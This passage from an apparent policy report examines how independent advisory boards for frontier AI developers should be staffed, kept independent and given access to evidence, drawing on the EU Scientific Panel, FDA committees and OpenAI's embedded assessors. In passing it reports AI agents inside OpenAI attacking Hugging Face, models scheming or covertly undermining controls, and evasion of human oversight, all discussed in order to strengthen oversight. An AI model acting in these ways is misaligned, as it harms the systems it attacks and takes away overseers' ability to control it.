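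Some reasons are too dangerous to publish, since a letter that explains exactly how a model helps with a pathogen could help someone make it. The developer could send a full reply to the board and the relevant authority, and publish a shorter one that gives the date, the finding, whether it followed the advice, and as much of its reasoning as is safe. The board should be able to object publicly if the short version misrepresents the full one. Otherwise, a developer could call a sharp disagreement a "constructive discussion", and confidentiality would prevent the members from correcting it.

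A developer that has to respond to its board's advice may consult the board less often or ask it narrower questions. Consultation near a threshold therefore has to be compulsory, and members need the right to raise matters themselves. Members may also soften their findings to avoid a public quarrel. That risk is harder to remove, though it helps if the charter protects members from dismissal during their term and requires publication of minority views.

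The more common failure will probably be that replies become routine. After a few years, the lawyers may have a standard reply that satisfies the charter but gives the reader no information. To counter this, the board could review each refusal after six months and record whether the developer's stated reasons held up. If an executive wrote that a safeguard would stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests and users got round it in a week, the board would have good reason to read that executive's next reply much more closely.

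## Who should sit on the board

A board can judge a developer's reasons for rejecting its advice only if some members know the subject well enough to tell a sound reason from a plausible excuse. Many people who know frontier models that well have worked for the developers, received money from them or hope to work for them. Whoever selects the members therefore has to decide how much expertise to give up for independence.

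### The knowledge behind a threshold decision

Decisions about thresholds need at least six kinds of knowledge. Evaluators know how to get the best performance out of a model and how test results can mislead. Biologists and computer security specialists know which steps of an attack people usually fail at. Risk analysts can judge how much to conclude from a small or messy set of results. Engineers who have trained frontier models know how the tested version might differ from the one customers will use. Lawyers can work out what the threshold's wording commits the developer to.

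Suppose the threshold is whether a model gives novices meaningful help producing a known virus. In a trial, 5 of 40 novices with the model complete a harmless stand-in for the work, compared with 2 of 40 who have only the internet. A virologist can judge whether the stand-in includes the steps at which real attempts fail, but she might overlook that the difference of 7.5 percentage points could be due to chance. A risk analyst would calculate that the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −5 to +20 points, so the model might be useless or might raise novices' success rate by 20 points. But he can't say whether finishing the stand-in would bring anyone close to a working virus.

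An evaluator might then notice that the model refused many of the novices' questions. A security specialist could estimate how quickly an attacker would get around those refusals, and an engineer might ask whether the developer kept training the model after the trial. Someone also has to decide whether help counts as "meaningful" if the novices failed but got further than they would have without it.

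*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes confidential panels to check safety claims in papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In the paper's invented example, a panel examines a claim, based on 2,400 prompts, that a model is below a threshold for weapons of mass destruction. The panel finds that the automated grader disagreed with human graders on about 8 per cent of a sample, that the testers did not give the model the tools to work as an agent, and that nobody checked whether it recognised the test. Biologists could easily miss these faults in the evaluation, while evaluators could just as easily miss that the prompts left out the hardest laboratory step.

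The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) listed eight areas of expertise, including evaluation, cyber offence, developers' own security and the measurement of computing power. Each candidate needed only one. Law was not among the eight, though the panel includes legal scholars such as Michèle Finck. Candidates also needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and proven scientific impact. These requirements probably favour academics over, say, a security engineer who has spent ten years breaking into corporate networks for clients but has published nothing. Most members work in academia, according to the Commission.

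### What independence consists of

Financial independence is the easiest kind to check. A member might receive a salary, consulting fees or a research grant from a developer, or own its shares. Career ties are harder to see because they can involve future jobs. A researcher who hopes to join a developer next year may have received nothing from it yet.

Who appoints and removes members matters even when they have no ties to any developer. If the company or public authority that a board advises chooses the members and decides whether to renew their terms, it can replace the ones who give unwelcome advice.

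Members who trained together, or who entered AI safety for the same reasons, may also share an outlook and read an ambiguous result the same way. The Irish Times (2026) quotes Beth Barnes, who founded METR, as saying that an AI catastrophe might be the highest risk of death that a young and healthy person faces in the next few years. Someone who believes that will probably want a wider margin of safety than someone who regards frontier models as ordinary software. Neither belief is a conflict of interest, and excluding everyone with a firm view of AI risk would leave the board with few members who had thought about it much.

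Official definitions of independence tend to focus on money and control. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, describes it as freedom from a developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. This definition applies to outside evaluators, not members of the Scientific Panel. The AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators' independence, which sensibly treats it as a matter of degree. But an evaluator could score well under this definition and still hope for a job at the company whose model she tests.

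### How the EU chose its panel

The EU's rules allow a panel of up to 60 members, and the European Commission filled all 60 places from an open call. Each of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) should have at least one national on the panel and may have no more than three. Nationals of these countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats, or 48 of 60. If two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one from the underrepresented gender.

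*Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025) objected to the national quotas before the appointments. Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would each have an expert prepared for this work. He urged the Commission to use the exception that the rules permit if no qualified person applies or if the quota would leave gaps in expertise. He also wanted the panel to include independent evaluators and people in their twenties and thirties, and warned against "a panel of retirees".

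The published list has 49 nationals of the European Economic Area (EEA) and 11 people from elsewhere, one fewer than the 12 allowed by the four-fifths rule. Every EEA country except Liechtenstein has a member. The quotas may have done less harm than Zenner feared because they depend on nationality, not on where a person works. Mantas Mazeika counts as Lithuanian but is a research scientist at the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, according to CAIS's *Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026). Still, two of the members best known for work on biological risks, Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu, are Australian and Canadian. The panel is full, so another such specialist could join only if a member left.

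### The EU panel's conflict rules and its members' ties

The European Commission does not allow members to be employees of an AI provider during their term, or to have a contract with one that could affect their independence. This rule covers all providers of AI systems, not only frontier developers. The ban ends with the term, so a member could then join a developer immediately.

Candidates must also declare looser ties. The form covers jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts, scientific advisory boards and research support over the past five years, including support for the candidate's research organisation. It also covers current investments of more than €10,000 in any one company, patents, public positions on AI and the interests of close family members. A declared tie does not necessarily count as a conflict. If officials find a conflict, they can reject the candidate or appoint her with restrictions,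 such as keeping her out of certain discussions and votes. Members' declarations are public.

Members have several kinds of publicly known ties to AI developers. Miles Brundage, *Frontier AI Auditing*'s lead author, worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024, and Jacob Hilton was a researcher there before he moved to a nonprofit. Hjalmar Wijk is chief scientist at METR (METR, *Hjalmar Wijk*), which has evaluated an OpenAI model under a non-disclosure agreement. METR's stated policy is not to accept payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has used free model access and computing credits. The rule against contracts applies to members personally, so an employer's agreement with a developer does not automatically disqualify its staff.

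METR also has a tie to the addressee, the European Commission, which has hired it and other outside specialists to help regulators spot signs that models are evading human oversight, according to The Irish Times. The independence rule doesn't mention such work for the Commission. Under a separate provision, if the Commission appoints a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf, it must consider whether the appointment would compromise the member's current work for the panel and, if so, give the panel work to someone else.

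These ties mostly reflect how small the field is, and none of them shows that a member's judgement is unsound. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and four other members belong or have belonged to one Cambridge research centre, according to the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity. ELLIS (2026), a large European network of AI researchers, says ten of its affiliates are on the panel. A reader who checks the declarations one at a time could easily miss such clusters, so the Commission should also publish a summary for the whole panel.

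The panel is less independent of the Commission than of developers. The Commission appoints the members for two years and decides whether to renew them. It can dismiss members who break the rules on independence or confidentiality. The call for candidates adds a vaguer ground for dismissal, being "no longer capable of contributing effectively". Members recommend a chair and vice-chair, but the Commission appoints them. This causes little trouble while the panel and the AI Office want the same things, but if they disagreed about a model, a member who wanted a second term would have a reason to keep quiet.

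### Four remedies for ties to developers

A board can deal with ties through exclusion, recusal, disclosure or balance.

| Remedy | What it means for a person with a tie | Cost in expertise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | She can't join the board | High, since the board loses her knowledge on every question | Doesn't cover hopes of a future job |
| Recusal | She withdraws from matters involving that developer | Moderate, but greatest for the developer she knows best | She may still favour or resent its rivals |
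| Disclosure | She takes part and her tie is public | Low, unless publicity deters good candidates | Leaves the influence in place |
| Balance | She sits with people who have other ties or none | Low, but the board may need more members | Doesn't correct for ties that most members share |

The longer former employees of AI developers must wait before joining the board, the more out of date their knowledge may be. In late 2026, an engineer who left a developer five years earlier will have left before the release of ChatGPT and may have little first-hand knowledge of how developers now train models. The FDA has faced a similar trade-off between independence and expertise, and it can grant waivers that let experts with financial conflicts sit on its committees. In 2007 Congress told the agency to grant fewer waivers each year, but Congress dropped the limit in 2012 after complaints that the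 agency was struggling to find qualified members.

Vishwarupe and colleagues combine exclusion and recusal in their proposal for NeurIPS. A panel would have five to seven members with fixed three-year terms. Members could be academics who had received no funding from a frontier developer for two years, staff of government AI safety institutes, or evaluators whose organisation did not get most of its money from a single developer. Industry researchers could advise on particular papers but not vote, and the panel would have to record their contribution.

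Members would have to withdraw if they had a recent funding tie to the organisation behind a paper, a close relative there, or more of its shares than an ordinary index fund would give them. The proposal's main text would also require them to withdraw over any "prior collaboration" in the past five years, but the appendix narrows this to co-authorship. An evaluator who spent months testing a developer's models without publishing anything with its staff would therefore have to withdraw under the main text but not under the appendix.

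Even the narrower rule could exclude people with very distant ties. AI papers often have a dozen or more authors. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Brundage, for example, wrote a 2025 paper on outside reviews of safety frameworks with twelve others. If one co-author of such a paper joined a developer and submitted its next safety claim, the other thirteen would have to step aside. EU officials can instead decide case by case whether a tie matters, which keeps more experts available but gives the officials more discretion.

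Recusal can also affect the result of a vote. If ten members of the EU panel had to abstain because of ties to a developer, a qualified alert would still need 31 votes, which is 62 per cent of the remaining 50 members. A charter should instead require a majority of the members eligible to vote, with a minimum number present.

Disclosing funding and interests is the easiest step, and a public body has little excuse for not doing it. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that the panel's report named its donors but gave no amounts and included no declarations of members' interests. They stress that these omissions are not evidence of improper influence.

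But disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. When they had to disclose this, they gave even higher estimates, and the guessers did not discount them enough. The effect may be weaker on an AI board, whose members are not strangers and have reputations to protect, but the board should not assume that declaring a tie makes it harmless.

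### Financial ties and votes in medicine

The FDA's advisory committees provide some of the best evidence on whether conflicts of interest are associated with how members vote. A 2006 *JAMA* study by Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At 73 per cent of the meetings, at least one voting participant disclosed a conflict, but only 1 per cent of committee members were recused. For the 76 meetings about a particular product, the researchers recalculated the votes without the people who had conflicts. This usually reduced support for the product slightly, but never changed which side had the majority.

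Genevieve Pham-Kanter's 2014 study in *The Milbank Quarterly* covered a longer period, from 1997 to 2011, and distinguished between kinds of tie. She reported that members with a financial interest only in the company behind the drug had about one and a half times the odds of voting for it as members with no ties. Members who served on an advisory board for that company alone had about five times the odds. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors did not differ clearly from those with none.

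If members without ties vote in favour half the time, these odds mean that a member with an interest in that company alone would vote in favour about 60 per cent of the time, and a member of its advisory board 83 per cent. On a board of twelve, four members with ties would add an average of 0.4 votes in favour if each had only an interest in the company, and 1.3 if each sat on its advisory board. That would rarely change the result of a lopsided vote but could change a close one, and votes on disputed threshold cases are likely to be close.

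These studies don't prove that money changed anyone's mind, because companies may hire people who already like their products. But the FDA had usually screened out people with the most serious conflicts before the meetings, so the results may understate the effect of unscreened ties. Financial stakes in AI can also be much larger than a typical consulting fee, since a former employee may still own shares worth more than the rest of her savings.

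A reasonable policy for an AI board would exclude anyone who works for a developer, owns its shares or is discussing a job there. It would require members to recuse themselves for two years after other paid work and to disclose that work for five. The medical results also give some support for choosing people who have worked with several developers over people who know only one. Engineers still at the developer can answer the board's questions as non-voting witnesses, provided someone on the board knows enough to challenge them.

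### Google's advisory council of 2019

An attempt at balance can also fail if the organiser doesn't say what it is balancing. On 26 March 2019, Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to consider difficult questions about AI and other technologies. Its members included academics in computing, philosophy and behavioural economics, as well as a former American diplomat. Google also chose Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company.

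More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James because of her positions on transgender people and immigration. Others objected to Gibbens because of the military uses of drones. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew within days. Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

There was a case for including a conservative. AI affects people of all political views, and a council picked to suit Google's employees might have had little credibility elsewhere. But Google had not published criteria for what knowledge or viewpoint each member should contribute, so it had no good answer when critics asked why these eight people should advise it. The council also combined giving technical advice with representing parts of the public. These tasks need different members, because a representative doesn't need an expert's technical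 knowledge.

An open call with published criteria, like the EU's, would have made Google defend those criteria instead of a list of names, though it would not have prevented the argument over James. A developer could also ask an outside committee to nominate candidates and publish the shortlist for comment before it appoints anyone.

### Size, terms, pay and staff

The board in the NeurIPS proposal would have five to seven members, and the EU panel has 60. A panel of five can have a proper conversation, but it can't cover six fields, and one recusal may remove its only virologist. Twelve members, two from each of six fields, is a good starting size for a single developer's board. The EU has a stronger case for a large panel because the panel covers many developers and helps national authorities.

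A large panel has to work through small teams. The EU panel's teams of three are too small for the virus question unless some of their members know more than one field. The panel can get outside help through hearings, but it must publish who took part and what it concluded, so hearings are poorly suited to questions that depend on restricted information.

Longer terms give members time to learn from earlier cases, but their technical knowledge becomes dated. All 60 appointments to the EU panel end in mid-2028, and if the Commission renewed few of them, the panel would lose most of its experienced members at once. Non-renewable three-year terms would remove the incentive to please whoever decides on renewals. A board of twelve could replace four members each year, so that two-thirds would always have some experience of its earlier cases.

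Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that checking one paper takes a panel 40 to 60 hours, or roughly 6 to 12 hours per member. A release decision would surely take longer. If each review took a member 40 hours and the board did six a year, each member would work about 30 days a year. At $1,500 a day, twelve members would cost $540,000 a year, which is very little for a large developer. Without pay, the board would mostly attract people who are already rich or whose employers let them do the work.

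Who controls the money matters more. Meta pays for its Oversight Board through a trust, so that managers can't easily cut a member's pay after an unwelcome ruling. A developer could pay several years' fees into a trust in advance. Fees should be the same whatever the members conclude, and should cover work they start themselves, which the EU panel's fees don't.

Part-time members also need staff to read test transcripts, check calculations and keep track of earlier advice. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre jointly provide the EU panel's secretariat. The secretariat also manages members' conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. Sharing staff saves money and gives members staff who know the files, but the same officials may prepare both the AI Office's position and the panel's criticism of it. Even two or three analysts whom the board hires and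 can dismiss would make it less dependent on the body it advises.

### Members who speak for the public

The EU keeps public representation mostly separate from expert advice. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*, an Advisory Forum includes people from civil society and industry as well as academics, while the Scientific Panel consists of independent experts. The FDA combines the two. Many of its committees include a voting consumer representative and a nonvoting industry representative.

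Members of the public can help set thresholds, because a threshold partly expresses how much danger people should have to accept, and a virologist has no special authority on that question. They may also ask why a test that everyone in the field uses should convince anyone outside it, a question specialists sometimes stop asking.

However, one or two people can't represent the whole public, and a company could choose people likely to agree with it and then claim public approval. These members may also have to defer to the specialists on technical evidence, in which case their votes would give extra weight to the largest bloc of experts. Training would help, but nobody can learn enough virology and model evaluation in a week to judge a close result.

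A board could add to its twelve experts two public members who would vote only on changes to a threshold or on how much risk is tolerable. Only the experts would vote on whether a model has crossed a threshold. The public members would still attend those discussions, because they would struggle to judge where a threshold should be without seeing how the board applies it. An outside body, such as a consumer organisation or a parliamentary committee, should nominate the public members, so that the developer doesn't choose who speaks for the people its models might harm.

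## What the board is allowed to see

A board can judge only the evidence it receives. If a developer gives the board's virologist a one-page summary of a laboratory trial, she can't tell whether the trial included the steps at which real attempts fail, however well she knows those steps. Developers have good reasons to withhold some material, but a developer with something to hide can cite the same reasons.

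### Three reasons for restricting information

Information may be a trade secret, a security risk or dangerous knowledge, and each calls for different protection. If a board member leaked a trade secret, such as an efficient training method, the main harm would be to the developer, which would lose an advantage over its rivals. A confidentiality contract and a temporary ban on working for a rival are probably enough protection, so the whole board can read such material. Most AI trade secrets lose their value within a few years, and the duty to keep them secret can then end.

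Security-sensitive information would help an attacker, for example by revealing how the developer stores a model's weights. A contract is weak protection because a member could honor it and still have her laptop hacked. Members should read this material on the developer's premises, using the developer's devices, and take no copies. The material stays sensitive until the developer has fixed any weakness it reveals.

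Some knowledge would do harm in almost anyone's hands. If a model correctly explains a difficult step in making a pathogen and the transcript leaks, nobody can take it back, and the danger may last for decades. Perhaps only two biologists on the board need to read the transcript. They can tell the other members whether the explanation is correct and how hard it would be to find elsewhere, without repeating the explanation itself.

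A developer that protected all evidence as strictly as it protected that transcript would keep most board members from seeing most of it. The developer could also label an embarrassing result a security risk. The charter should therefore require the developer to give a reason for each restriction and choose a protection that fits that reason.

Established precautions can reduce the risks of outside access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven of these risks, including theft of the model, stolen passwords, accidental exposure and access that outlasts the evaluation. The paper, written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, proposes mostly ordinary security practices, such as giving each person only the access a task needs, for as long as the task lasts. Google supported the work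 and staff of frontier developers took part, so the paper may reflect developers' worries more than evaluators'. But it makes a blanket refusal harder to defend, because a developer that cites security can be asked to say which risk it means and why the matching precaution would fail.

Outsiders also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that sees a test in advance can train its model on the questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes tests that use secure computation, a set of techniques for calculating with data that stays hidden from one of the parties. In one such arrangement, three Google DeepMind researchers write, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The secure computation for a confidential biosecurity benchmark took just over a minute.

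### Five levels of access

A board's access can range from reading a summary to running its own tests. At each level, the board can check some of the developer's claims but must take others on trust.

| What the board gets | What it can check | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A written summary | Whether the conclusion follows from the reported facts | That the facts are correct and complete |
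| Raw test results and transcripts | Scores, refusals and how the model reached its answers | That these are all the tests, run on the right version |
| Internal documents | What staff knew, when they knew it and who disagreed | That daily practice follows the documents |
| Interviews with staff | Unwritten practice, abandoned tests and private doubts | That the right people are there and can speak freely |
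| Tests of its own | What the model can do under the board's conditions | That the developer uses or releases the same version |

OpenAI's laboratory test of GPT-6 Astra shows the difference between the first two levels. If board members had seen a summary that reported only the share of correct answers, they would have concluded that the model was below OpenAI's cut-off. The raw results would have let them see that the model's many refusals left this in doubt.

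Some claims concern a developer's practices rather than the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of the model. No test of the model could confirm that, so the board would need the monitoring records and probably a conversation with the engineers who maintain the monitoring system.

The board's own tests also vary in depth. Hurel and colleagues distinguish black-box access, in which testers send questions and read the answers, from white-box access, which includes the weights, the training data and the development documents. Grey-box access is in between and shows some of the model's internal signals. A board with black-box access can establish that a dangerous ability exists by finding it, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that none exists, because testers with more time or better tools might have found one.

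Members also need access early enough to catch problems that arise during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates AI models, so it stands to gain from this conclusion, but the facts support it, since the agents were still under evaluation inside OpenAI when they attacked.

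Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how far readers can rely on an audit. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the top level, they could rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect the result. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general. They want the leading developers to reach the second soon, which would give auditors more access to non-public information and make them less reliant on the company's word. The third and fourth are not yet feasible.

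A board with all five kinds of access would still fall short of the fourth level, because a determined developer could forge a file or coach its staff. For now, a board can guard fairly well against a developer that cherry-picks and exaggerates evidence, but not against one that fabricates it.

### The selection problem

A developer can mislead a board with documents that are all accurate. Suppose the developer has 10,000 transcripts of a model at work, and the model deceives its user in 50 of them. If the developer picks the transcripts, members could read 600 and find nothing wrong. If the board draws 100 at random, it has about a 39 per cent chance of seeing at least one deception, and with 600 the chance is about 95 per cent. Random selection protects the board only if the developer gives it a complete list of transcripts to draw from.

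A clinical trial's monitoring committee is better placed than an AI advisory board, because it sees results that the sponsor hasn't seen. An AI developer usually knows all its results before it decides which to send to the board. The selection may be innocent, since busy staff tend to send the tidy experiments and leave out the confusing ones. But the developer can then announce that independent experts have reviewed the evidence, and the members' reputations will lend credibility to claims they never examined. If a regulator or an insurer becomes less careful as a result, the board may have done more harm than good.

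It also matters which incidents the board reviews. California is suing OpenAI, and the state's attorney general says the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, ITPro reports. This is one side's claim in a lawsuit, but if the developer asked a board to review only the famous incident, the board could not find out whether there were 79 others.

Even unlimited access isn't enough if board members lack the time to use it. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. In such a case, the agents select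 what people see, and people may not notice what the agents leave out.

### How a charter can limit selection

The simplest remedy is a fixed list of evidence that the developer must deliver for every model near a threshold. The list could include every test run (even abandoned ones), the exact model version used in each, a random sample of transcripts, all serious incidents since the last review, and any written objections from staff. The developer and the board would agree on the list before testing starts, when neither knows which items will be awkward.

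No list will cover everything, and members will often learn what to ask for only after reading the first batch, so they also need a right to ask for more. If a note mentions "the earlier run", for example, they have good reason to ask what happened in it. The EU panel has to send its requests through the AI Office, but a company's board could ask the developer directly and expect an answer within, say, five working days.

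Talking to staff helps the board find material that isn't on the list. The board should choose whom to interview and hold the interviews without a manager present, and employees should be able to approach members unprompted. The developer would have to promise not to punish anyone for talking to the board, though staff might not trust that promise until someone has tested it. The people most eager to talk may have a grievance or a project to defend, so members should look for documents that confirm what they hear.

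Finally, the board should record every time the developer refuses a request for evidence. An entry might show that members asked for the transcripts of an abandoned hacking test, that the developer declined on security grounds, and that the board therefore can't say whether the model's failure in the later test was typical. A careful developer will sometimes refuse, so one refusal proves little, but ten about the same safeguard are more worrying. The charter should also treat a claim as unproven if the developer withholds the evidence for it, so that the developer doesn't benefit from secrecy.

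### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer for a period with access to internal material. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presented outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims. But until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that will work more closely with it.

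| Assessor | What it will examine | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | One run only in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results on models in internal use only |
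| Goodfire | Training runs, through analysis of the model's internal workings | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Together, the assessors' access covers most of the levels in the earlier table. According to OpenAI's announcement, it can include unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says the team will get relevant code and data and can query intermediate versions of a model. OpenAI may withhold material because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely for being unfavourable.

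The rules on staff contact are stricter. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If another employee approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined, according to the terms quoted by thezvi.

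This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, since an employee may be mistaken. But it works badly for what interviews are best at revealing, such as a doubt that nobody wrote down. An assessor can hardly prove independently that someone had such a doubt, and the developer has little reason to confirm it.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce has similar terms and will publish the access it requested and what OpenAI declined, which is close to the record of refusals that a board needs. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part. Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, and it can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI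 foundation's board of directors. That committee will also receive the unredacted report, so managers can't keep an unwelcome finding from the directors who can halt a release.

### The promise of employee-like access

The agreements give assessors less than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as an employee, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published later that month, welcomed the commitments but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

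In November, critics objected to the assessors' limited access and the narrow scope of the assessments. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment was narrower than METR had proposed. thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

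Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also complained. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly withdraw. According to thezvi, the stated reason for the dismissals was that the researchers had improperly shared information while working with outsiders on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

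OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a procedure for getting statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

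Some of the critics have reasons to be hostile. The fired researchers are in dispute with their former employer, and the parent organisation of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI over copyright. But their main point doesn't depend on their credibility, because Transluce states in its announcement that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI's answer is a reasonable argument for starting small, but it defends the earlier promise poorly, because there were no standards when Altman made that promise either.

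Assessors with narrow access can still answer narrow questions. Transluce could well establish that a particular alignment test misses a common kind of deception. Apollo's question is broader, and EconoTimes, a minor outlet, says in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) that researchers at Nightingale fear the limits could prevent a definitive finding. A board that relied on the assessors' reports should ask to read the unredacted versions and treat any question the assessors could not examine as open.

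Anthropic seems to have been slower than OpenAI to act on its own pledge. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* credits Anthropic with the idea but says OpenAI was apparently the first to put it into practice. METR's reviews of some of Anthropic's risk reports are useful, but they start from an argument the company has already written.

### The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

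Reviewers can find serious faults with very little access if the developer has published its reasoning. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind published one arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports how six outsiders examined the argument.

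The reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or about 620 hours between them. A twelve-member board would have 480 hours if each member gave 40 to a review. The reviewers worked from the published paper and had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified its main claim at the start and could comment on a draft at the end. They first read the paper separately and noted their concerns. They then checked the logic of each step, worked out for themselves how the model could cause harm, and built the best arguments they could against the claim.

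Google DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances. The company said tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

Some of the defects were missing definitions. The paper didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. It applied to "internal deployment", which could have meant a few research teams or all of Google, with some 185,000 employees. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether anyone had used the safety case to decide on the model's release, or whether it was only a research exercise.

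The paper also gave too little evidence for its premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, from which it inferred that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers cited two accidents that caused major damage without any stealth. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes in 2012. The Knight Capital example is weaker because the loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. A deliberate saboteur might also attract more suspicion than someone who makes a mistake. But the CrowdStrike crash shows that a single change can do enormous damage if ordinary controls fail.

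The reviewers also criticised the paper for not specifying when the safety case would stop being valid. Developers deliberately improve models' understanding of their circumstances because this makes the models more useful, so a safety case that relies on models lacking this understanding may soon be out of date.

They did not receive a description of the whole system around the model, such as its tools and memory, or of the oversight that applied to it. They also lacked the engineering records that would normally support a safety case, including lists of hazards and estimates of risk, and couldn't tell whether these records existed. Some of the gaps they found may therefore be in the paper rather than in Google DeepMind's knowledge. A board with access to internal documents could have checked this quickly.

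The review praised Google DeepMind for arguing more openly than most developers do. Critics can find more mistakes in a detailed argument than in a paragraph of reassurance, so boards should be careful not to judge a company more harshly because it published its reasoning.

### The H5N1 papers of 2011 and 2012

A board's advice can depend on what it has seen, as a biosecurity case shows. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advises the US government on research that others could misuse. In autumn 2011 it reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu, which rarely infects people but had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each produced an altered virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use in place of people in flu experiments.

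The members unanimously opposed full publication. On 20 December 2011, the government announced their advice that the journals *Science* and *Nature* should print the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work.

Both teams revised their papers, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. Members heard from the researchers and received a closed intelligence briefing. This time they voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after some further clarification. The government accepted the advice in April, and the papers appeared in May and June.

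Many people had thought that Fouchier's virus killed ferrets that caught it through the air, and his rewritten paper made clear that it had not. The members also heard more about how the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. Partial publication had become less attractive because officials had not found a workable way to give the omitted details only to scientists who needed them.

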